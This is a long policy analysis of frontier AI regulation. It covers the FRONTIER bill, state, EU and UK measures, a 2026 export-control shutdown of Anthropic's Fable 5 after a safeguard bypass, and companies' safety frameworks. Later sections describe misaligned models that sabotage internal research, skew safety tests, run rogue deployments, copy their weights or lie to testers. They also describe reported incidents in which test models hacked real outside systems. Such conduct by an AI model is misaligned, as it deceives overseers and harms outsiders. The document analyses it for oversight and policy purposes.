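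The auditor, at least, would have a strong reason to find faults. The department must revoke an auditor's licence if a model the auditor verified turns out to fall short, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This addresses Bullock's worry about compliant auditors better than any rule on who pays them.

The standard that auditors apply is more troubling. They accept safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Suppose a company forecasts $2 trillion in benefits from a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $0.5 trillion, so the model passes. Many people would find this standard sensible for bridges but reckless for something that might escape human control. A company can also make its model more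 likely to pass by forecasting higher sales.

FRONTIER would do more against misuse through a company's own service than against misuse of downloaded copies. An order can make a developer withdraw a model from its customers, but it cannot retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The misaligned insider raises a different problem because FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk, like SB 53's, excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. If an agency gives a misaligned model access to its networks, the developer could argue that the danger comes from the agency's lawful decision. The loss-of-control report would still be due, because that reporting category doesn't depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, but an emergency order would be harder to justify.

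The sponsors narrowed preemption to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children. California, New York and Illinois would lose their frontier AI laws, which is close to the one-for-one exchange that Bullock said would be reasonable. But the sponsors' summary includes nothing for whistleblowers and nothing like the draft's $100 million a year for staff. The new office would therefore have fewer tips about problems that companies had not reported and fewer people to investigate them.

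### Other laws, orders and promises

Several other measures, some laws and some agreements, address the same subject. The table compares what each is meant to prevent with what it would require.

| Measure | Threat | Duty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same catastrophes as SB 53 | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Most incidents count only after someone has suffered harm |
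| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same catastrophes | Similar disclosure, plus a compulsory outside audit | The developer pays the auditor, and the law gives the state no explicit power to write audit rules |
| EU Code of Practice | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, mass manipulation | Assess and reduce risks; proceed only if they are acceptable | Signing is optional, and the developer sets its own test of what is acceptable |
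| EU definition of a serious incident | Death and serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Report the incident, sooner if it is graver | A failure that has harmed nobody may not count |
| June 2026 executive order | Powerful hacking by new models | Give the government access up to 30 days before release | Voluntary, and too late for an escape during development |
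| September 2026 White House accord | Unsafe practices inside AI companies | Form safety teams and hire outside auditors | Voluntary, with standards to follow after the auditors |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Catastrophe from a frontier model | Submit to outside evaluation; obey a court order against a model | Evaluators need no licence, and the government must prove imminence |
| Britain's Manchester Compact | AI that improves itself without human direction | Accept principles on oversight, disclosure and independent checks | No agreed text, and no duty on any company yet |

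New York's RAISE Act lost its strongest provision before it was signed. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, much as SB 1047 would have. CSIS also reports that both RAISE and SB 53 lost a requirement for outside evaluation before they became law, but Illinois kept it. The remaining rules mostly resemble what the leading companies already did, so they constrain a careless newcomer more than they change how those companies behave.

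The EU rules cover loss of control unevenly. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A model that only lies to its testers or switches off a monitor causes no such result. Yet regulators would most want to hear about these failures, because they show what the model might do with more access. The Code of Practice partly fills this gap by treating a model's copying of its own weights to the outside as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days. This directly covers one way a model could escape, even if it had not yet hurt anyone.

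President Trump's June order followed the discovery that Anthropic's Mythos model could find software vulnerabilities on a scale no earlier model had matched. Bullock describes a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test new models' offensive hacking abilities before release. Testing at that stage suits the threat because the government can warn the owners of vulnerable software before the public gets the model. But the programme only works if developers take part, and a developer has less reason to do so the more it has to hide. Officials will also learn little from these tests about whether a model would use its hacking ability against instructions.

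In a White House accord signed on September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards exist. At present, a company could fulfil the December promise with an auditor who checks very little. The order does little harm if the auditors' first reports come after the standards, which could also give critics a way to test the accord.

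On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. FRONTIER uses a similar phrase, but there the Secretary's order takes effect first and the developer challenges it afterwards. The difference matters most with an escaped model, which can copy itself in the hours it takes lawyers to prepare a case, and less with a planned release, where a judge can hear both sides while the model stays on the company's servers. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the wording that overrides state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

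An imminence test makes it harder for a hostile official to shut down a company over a remote or invented danger. But people usually know that a catastrophe is imminent only after the earlier steps have happened. A model may have helped with a bioweapon months before anyone buys DNA, and the evidence about a deceptive model may never look urgent. A test that required evidence of both dangerous ability and failed safeguards would let a court act sooner and still give it evidence to examine.

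The British proposal is the least developed. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", as the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. A government could sign a principle of human control without changing anything in a laboratory, because the principle states only the desired result. The compact could make disclosure and independent checks real duties if it named the events that companies must report and who may inspect the companies. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so developers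 in Britain will probably have neither before the G20 talks.

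## Why did the US government answer a hacking risk with a ban on foreign users?

In June 2026, the Trump administration decided that two of Anthropic's models were too dangerous to stay on the market. No federal official had an express power to remove an AI model from the market, so the administration used export control law, which governs what Americans send abroad or hand to foreigners. The resulting order restricted access by citizenship, although officials feared that hackers would get past a model's safeguards.

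### The launch, the shutdown and the return

In April Anthropic unveiled Mythos, which can combine the software flaws it finds into working attacks. The company did not release it to the public. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave access to a dozen American technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more, so that they could repair their own systems before hackers gained similar capabilities. On June 9 Anthropic released two successors built on a single underlying model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to vetted partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

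Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about the problem. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading laboratory's models, not only Anthropic's.

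Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

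On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in more than 99 percent of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found, but that it also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

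### An export in which nothing leaves the country

American export law covers information as well as goods. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence before anyone sends controlled "technology" out of the country. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, that also counts as an export to the person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Showing controlled blueprints to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco is therefore treated as exporting them to Canada.

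BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an *is informed* letter, which takes effect immediately and without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

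Lutnick's letter relied on two powers. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when a product poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person.

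Neither power fits remote use of a model well. When someone uses Fable 5, Anthropic's servers receive a request and send back an answer, while the model's weights and code stay on the servers. BIS said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that authority.

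Commerce has two possible replies. One is that access gradually becomes possession through distillation, in which a rival puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with compiled software, from which a skilled engineer can laboriously work out the source code. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes compiled software, so the mere possibility of extraction has not been enough to trigger the rule before. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggests the other reply, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain what someone needs to build an attack tool. But the letter named the models rather than any kind of answer.

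In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the government's authority at least plausible on its face. Bullock, who wanted Congress to start with a modest federal agency, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". No court has settled the matter. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

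Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to the weights, since they are the technology itself. But a control on the weights alone would affect only the foreign Anthropic employees who work with them, so the part of the order with the strongest legal basis did the least about hackers.

### If Anthropic had obeyed to the letter

Suppose Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality without error on June 12. The hacking threat would have five steps: (1) someone decides to break into a bank; (2) he opens a Fable 5 account; (3) he gets around the safeguards; (4) the model finds a flaw in the bank's software and writes code to exploit it; and (5) he breaks in and steals or destroys data.

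The order acts on the second step, and only for foreigners. An American extortionist would have kept his account, as would a foreign-born one with a green card. The safeguards would have stayed as weak as before, because the licence requirement did not oblige Anthropic to repair them. Every step would still happen with such an attacker, so the order fails the full-obedience test against the danger that prompted it. The worldwide shutdown did interrupt the chain, but Anthropic shut the models down for everyone only because it could not comply with the order as written.

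The administration's earlier demand that Anthropic fix the fault or withdraw the model matched the hacking risk much better. Fixing the fault acts on the third step and withdrawing the model acts on the second, whoever the attacker is.

The order also shut out people who could have helped. Rozenshtein warned that it might bar some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser say in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of the engineers. This conclusion is overstated, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. Still, the June 26 letter restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff only to Mythos 5. They had to wait four more days for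 Fable 5, the model whose safeguards needed fixing.

Outside testers were in a similar position. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists Britain's AI Security Institute among those who helped test Fable's safeguards before release. Under the order, British officials could not have checked the repair without a licence. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that the EU lost access to Mythos only days after Anthropic offered it.

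### The administration's reasons

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the administration had then acted reluctantly. Fortune (2026) reported that officials had told Politico the controls were a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of it would have happened if Anthropic had paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

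On this account, the order was meant to force a repair, and it targeted foreign users because that was what the available law allowed. This defence is fair, because Anthropic did build a better classifier in under three weeks. But the pressure to do so came from the breadth of the shutdown. A company that already verified its customers' identities could have cut off foreign users, kept selling to Americans and left the flaw unfixed.

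Lutnick's letter gave another reason, one to which nationality is relevant. He feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries, so the order extended the block to other foreign users through whom such a service might gain access. The government had in mind the case of SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that the White House had ordered Anthropic to cut the company off days earlier over alleged ties to China. SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it with China. The National Security Agency had reportedly been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

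If the threat is a Chinese intelligence unit working through a firm in a friendly country, a worldwide licence requirement makes more sense than one limited to a list of hostile states. It would deny the unit access unless an American lent or sold it an account. The order therefore matched this threat, though it was incomplete and far broader than it needed to be. This threat also explains why the order covered Mythos 5, which had few safeguards to get around and was protected mainly by the vetting of its users.

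This second threat does not explain the whole order. Fable 5 went back on sale almost worldwide as soon as it had a stronger classifier, with no new check on who was using it. Officials seem to have cared more about the safeguards than about users' nationality, at least for the public model. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* also cautions that the alleged China link behind the June decision rests on anonymous sources.

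### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic maintained throughout that the flaw was narrow. In its later tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. For one vulnerability, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could use it, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. If these results are right, even the total shutdown would not have kept a hacker from obtaining anything in Amazon's report, because he could have used Kimi, which an order to Anthropic does not cover.

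Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, thought the researchers had only obtained help that defenders need. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote (quoted in Ma, 2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order. More than 80 people had signed it by June 14, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, and nearly 150 had signed two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories worried that the restrictions would weaken the people who find and repair software flaws. Those people had also lost access to Mythos 5, although Amazon's report was about Fable 5.

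Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, and its comparison tests covered only what the bypass had produced so far. Officials were worried about what it might produce next, because Fable's classifiers restricted access to the full abilities of Mythos 5. An administration official told Axios that the government left other companies' models alone because they did not reach the bar set by Mythos. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The administration has published no evidence that the flaw was more serious than Anthropic admits, so Anthropic has the stronger argument on the public record.

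Neither side's view of the flaw justifies banning foreign users. Sacks believed the flaw was grave, but American criminals could have used it too. Anthropic believed it was slight, in which case foreign criminals would have gained very little from it.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls the June order a "poor fit" because export controls normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon. The order named no prohibited use and took a whole service away from a class of people.

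### What followed

On June 13, the day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised it as something no border could cut off. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the release as a direct response. Z.ai can't have trained a model overnight, so the order influenced at most the release date and the advertising. But that advertising would have been pointless a week earlier, before the shutdown. The Japanese laboratory Sakana also began to promise frontier abilities "without the risk of export controls".

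The order conflicted with Trump's programme for exporting American AI, which he created in July 2025 to sell allies ready-made packages of infrastructure, tools and models. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, said the order showed that officials no longer cared about the strategy behind the programme. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* reports that an industry source expected foreign customers to hesitate before committing to American products. This was a prediction made while the models were still offline, not a count of lost contracts, and a lobbyist in the same article thought the episode might be a one-off.

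Commerce and Anthropic settled the terms of the models' return in private. BIS usually explains its restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but here it published nothing from which other companies could learn what would trigger or end an order. In a June 18 letter, four House members, including Obernolte and Lieu, had asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, and which criteria would restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

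On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a wider release on July 8. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such a request is effectively an order now that companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler more or less agreed, telling the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path in the June executive order.

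### What a fitted order would have needed

An order aimed at the hacking threat would have required Anthropic to repair the fault in Fable 5's safeguards by a deadline or suspend the model for all users, including Americans. Engineers and outside testers of any nationality would have kept access, and Mythos 5 would have remained available to its vetted defenders. The suspension would have ended when an independent tester confirmed the repair. Any other company whose model had an equally dangerous fault would have faced the same order.

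Several reforms proposed afterwards would supply parts of this. The Atlantic Council wants Commerce to publish which abilities trigger a review and how severe a bug must be to count as an emergency, and wants Congress to write both into statute. CAISI would review models for safety, and BIS could restrict a model only on CAISI's written finding. People who study models would then decide whether one is dangerous. The Atlantic Council points out that CAISI currently lacks money and a confirmed director.

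The Atlantic Council's rules for emergencies are less convincing. The government would have to send committees of Congress a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" within 48 hours, and an order would lapse after 30 days without new evidence. A finding would have given Anthropic something specific to contest. But if the harm must already be under way, officials could not act at the best time, when researchers have discovered a universal bypass and no criminal has. The 30-day limit also would not have shortened the June order, which Lutnick lifted after 18 days.

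A measure of severity would work better than a test of ongoing harm. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others can find it. The June flaw would score low on the first two, based on Anthropic's evidence, which would justify a fast repair but hardly a recall. A universal bypass that anyone could find online would score high on most of the criteria, and a suspension for everyone would be reasonable. The companies would benefit from low scores, so CAISI or another outside body would have to do the scoring.

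Mayer Brown suggests a smaller change within export law. BIS could publish a control on models that meet stated technical criteria, using a category it keeps for newly sensitive items. Every developer would then know which models were covered. The control would still apply only to exports, so it would address the fear of foreign military use but do nothing about an American hacker. For the foreign threat, BIS could also restrict only particular countries and the firms that serve them.

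The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants any restriction to come with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to override it. Those checks matter more than usual here because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. People look for another purpose when an order fits its stated one badly, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether this order was a safety measure or an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked.

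Some security specialists would rather stop attacks at the target. Danny Jenkins, who runs the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that the government should concentrate on hardening computer systems, and showed that an older Claude model could already produce ransomware. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* similarly warns that focusing on the newest models may lead to neglect of basic protections, such as proper authentication. Like the screening of DNA orders, a well-defended network can stop attackers regardless of their nationality or the model they used. Securing millions of systems is slow, and Anthropic had given Mythos to its partners in April to speed up the work.

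## Do AI companies' safety policies cover the dangers the companies warn about?

The government improvised in June because no law defined when a model was too dangerous to sell. The leading developers had already written such rules for themselves in their safety frameworks. In a typical framework, the company picks a dangerous ability, sets a level at which it would have to act, and promises a safeguard for models that reach that level. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a framework. Some laws now require these documents, but companies still choose most of their contents.

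### Five companies compared

Amodei warns of dangers ranging from loss of control to economic disruption, and Altman and Brockman fear a superintelligence that nobody can control. Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Musk often speaks of existential risk from superintelligence, and Bullock contrasts these warnings with the "barebones" framework that Musk's company publishes. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has been vaguer, writing in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that the technology will raise "novel safety concerns".

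The table compares these warnings with the companies' frameworks. The entries for Anthropic and xAI are based on the July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30. The other three entries are based on texts from 2025, and companies revise these documents often.

| Company | Leaders' warnings | Dangers tracked | Threshold for action | Safeguard |
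|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Significant help with a weapon; ability to carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe likelier; AI progress at double speed | Filters and security for weapons; published risk reports for misalignment; monitoring, security projects and outside review for automated research |
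| OpenAI (April 2025) | Extinction, bioweapons, superintelligence beyond human control | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | "High" if a model could widen existing routes to severe harm, "Critical" if it could open new ones | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Extinction, bioweapons | Weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated research; misalignment, on an exploratory basis | A "critical capability level" for each danger | Security and limits on release; a reviewed safety argument for some internal uses |
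| Meta (2025) | "Novel safety concerns" from superintelligence | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | "High" if a model helps substantially with a listed catastrophe, "Critical" if it would uniquely enable one | No release at High; a halt to development at Critical |
| xAI (June 2026) | Existential risk from superintelligence | Weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; manipulation | xAI's own judgment that a risk is unacceptable, with no published numbers | Refusal training and filters; oversight, training against deception, tests in sandboxes |

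Meta's 2025 framework had the widest gap. It covered only crimes that people might commit with a model, yet a few months after publishing it, Meta began openly trying to build superintelligence. The framework promised to halt development, which is among the strongest responses in the table, but a model pursuing its own aims would not have triggered that promise.

Anthropic's gap is odder because none of the four capability thresholds in its policy covers hacking, the ability that led it to withhold Mythos from the public in April. Anthropic does have safeguards against hackers, such as Fable 5's classifiers and the vetting of Mythos users, so the gap is more in its policy than in its practice. But outsiders had no published hacking threshold for judging its decision to sell Fable 5. No company in the table has a threshold for economic disruption, a danger that a single developer can do little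 about.

Published rankings do not settle whether a company's safety framework addresses the dangers it names. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic first overall and gives xAI a failing grade. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the documents on 65 criteria that its researchers adapted partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Both reward careful risk management, but a company could do well on either while relying on a safeguard that does not address the danger it is meant for.

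### Locks, filters and the model inside

Nearly all the frameworks include two safeguards. The first is protecting model weights, since a thief who copies those files can run the model without the company's restrictions. Developers encrypt the weights, limit which staff can reach them and watch for large transfers. For its most dangerous models, Anthropic recommends security at roughly level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which should defeat most operations by the best state hackers. The second is filtering, in which a company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and adds classifiers to block those the model would still answer.

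The filter and the security around the model's weights both fit the bioweapon scenario well. The filter acts when an attacker asks the model for help, and the security keeps him from obtaining a copy without the filter.

By the full-obedience test, locks and filters do not match the threat of a misaligned model doing research inside the company that made it. Even if every lock and filter worked perfectly, the model could plant a flaw in its successor's training or skew the results of a safety test while carrying out an ordinary assignment. It would not have to steal anything, because its developers have given it access to their code and computers, and it would not need a dangerous request that a filter could catch.

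When Anthropic excluded sophisticated human insiders from its standard for protecting model weights in May 2025, it acknowledged that its threat models for automated research generally do not depend on the theft of weights and "instead entail AI systems engaging in autonomous internal sabotage". The mismatch is plainer in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which lists security controls as the specific safeguard for a model that reaches the first threshold for self-improvement. These controls would keep a rival from stealing a model that speeds up research, but they do not address what the model does in OpenAI's own laboratory. Elsewhere the framework describes ways to contain a misaligned model, including close oversight and limits on its autonomy.

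Security offers some protection against misalignment. A model that tried to copy itself to an outside server would face the same barriers as a human thief, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the protection of weights among the measures that could block a misaligned model. But this only addresses escape, and a model could commit sabotage without escaping.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without any human knowing (METR's *Progress Report* (2026)).

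Anthropic's policy lists well-known measures against sabotage: separate compartments for sensitive work, review of the code that models write, monitoring of how staff and models use AI internally, and evidence that a model has no tendency to deceive. But it lists them as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. In the column for its own plans, under misaligned AI, Anthropic promises to describe its models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk in its reports. It still expects to meet the industry recommendations, and the August report devotes long sections to monitoring and sandboxes (sealed computing environments), so its practices may fit the threat better than its commitments do.

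### The same gap in government

American agencies have the reverse problem. Their insider-risk programmes may miss models altogether, because most of the underlying rules define an insider as "a person" or "personnel". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from researchers at Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, reports that staff can now use the military's GenAI.mil service, which has more than 1.3 million users, to build agents that work with sensitive unclassified data, and that other models run on classified networks.

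The official definition of insider risk would suit models well if it covered them, because it includes harm done by an insider "wittingly or unwittingly", so an agency would not have to prove that a model had intentions. The researchers recommend testing each model in the setting where an agency will use it, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that work even if both fail. They also want agencies to decide in advance which behaviour should lead them to revoke a model's access, much as they do for staff with security clearances.

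This remedy addresses several steps in the chain, from the failed test to the late discovery. Apollo has an interest in the recommendation because it tests models for these behaviours, but the gap in the rules is still real. The evidence that models would behave this way is weaker. Most of it comes from experiments that tempt a model to misbehave, and the researchers accept that a model may act differently in ordinary use.

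### What an honesty score can measure

A threshold for loss of control is harder to set than one for weapons. A tester can ask biologists whether a model's advice would help a novice build a weapon, but no comparable test shows that a company is about to lose control of a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that metrics for loss of control do not yet exist.

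In August 2025, xAI published a risk management framework that set a numerical threshold for loss of control, one of its two categories of risk (xAI, 2025). xAI treated the risk as acceptable if a model's dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that Ren and colleagues (2025) designed to separate lying from ignorance. A tester first asks a neutral question, such as whether a product has a defect, to find out what the model believes. The tester then puts the model under pressure, perhaps by telling it to speak for the manufacturer, and checks whether its answer contradicts that belief. The dishonesty rate is the share of cases in which it does.

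The rate matters because overseers often depend on models' reports, and a model that readily lies under light pressure is an unreliable source on its own behaviour. But the test covers only statements in a short conversation. It does not show what a model does when it has tools and hours to work, or whether it can get around a monitor. A model that recognises the test may also answer honestly during it and lie elsewhere.

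Even as a measure of honesty, the limit was very loose, since a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would have passed. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, called the limit "crazy". A week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. The company argued that the model was weaker than Grok 4 in dangerous skills and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The first argument is reasonable, because a dishonest model with little ability cannot do much harm. The second is hard to accept, because a coding agent runs commands on real computers and has more opportunity to do damage than a chatbot.

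xAI no longer names MASK. The framework that xAI (2025) wrote for California's law in December still had numerical thresholds, but the June 2026 version has none. It refers to a set of benchmarks, simulated deployments in sandboxes and monitoring after release, and calls exact loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". These methods come closer to the threat than an honesty score does, because they look at what a model does. But outsiders could catch xAI breaking a limit of 50 percent, and they cannot do that with a limit that exists only as the company's judgment.

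Anthropic has also stopped relying on a single score. In its August report, it argues in steps that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, that its tests would probably have revealed severe misalignment, and that its monitoring would probably catch much of what remained. It also lists ways this argument could fail, such as models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic believes. This is more honest than a score, but readers have to trust Anthropic's judgment of its own evidence, some of which they cannot see.

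### Categories that come and go

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers its safety framework tracks. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, meaning the risk that people could misuse a model to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It said the change built on its research into how AI manipulates people.

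xAI added manipulation in June 2026 and took the wording from the EU's Code of Practice, whose safety chapter it has signed. OpenAI signed the code too, so it has to assess manipulation for European regulators regardless of what its own framework covers. For this category, outside rules seem to have done at least as much as any new discovery about the danger.

Anthropic made a less noticed change that bears on loss of control. Its first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a threshold for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company made that ability a "checkpoint" for more testing instead, because it had decided that the level it first considered did not justify the stronger safeguards. That was a reasonable judgment about the models of 2024, but a company that keeps adjusting a threshold as models approach it may never act on it.

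### When test models reached real systems

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

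Weight security and filters were irrelevant to these incidents, because nobody stole any weights and a hacking test has to let the model hack. The incidents called for a sealed test environment, an alarm on traffic leaving it, and a model that stops when its target looks like a real system. The August report lists sandboxing during training and evaluation, so the first safeguard existed, but someone had left the sandbox open. That remedy matched the threat but was poorly carried out, and better checks on test environments would fix the problem. The third safeguard was missing because training had produced models that kept going when they should have stopped, and a sandbox cannot correct that behavior.

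An honesty score would not have helped predict the incidents, since the models hid nothing. The incidents, which were break-ins to a few companies' systems, also fell far below the misalignment threshold in Anthropic's policy, which concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The policy has no lower threshold for reckless behaviour short of sabotage, even though such behaviour is probably the best early evidence anyone will get.

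CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) report events similar to Anthropic's. Meta's 2025 framework had no category for a model that attacks outsiders without a criminal asking it to.

### A threshold met in November

The second test of fit concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at double the normal rate of progress, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Suppose more computing power and better algorithms each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, for a ninefold gain in total. Because gains compound, a year at double speed would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

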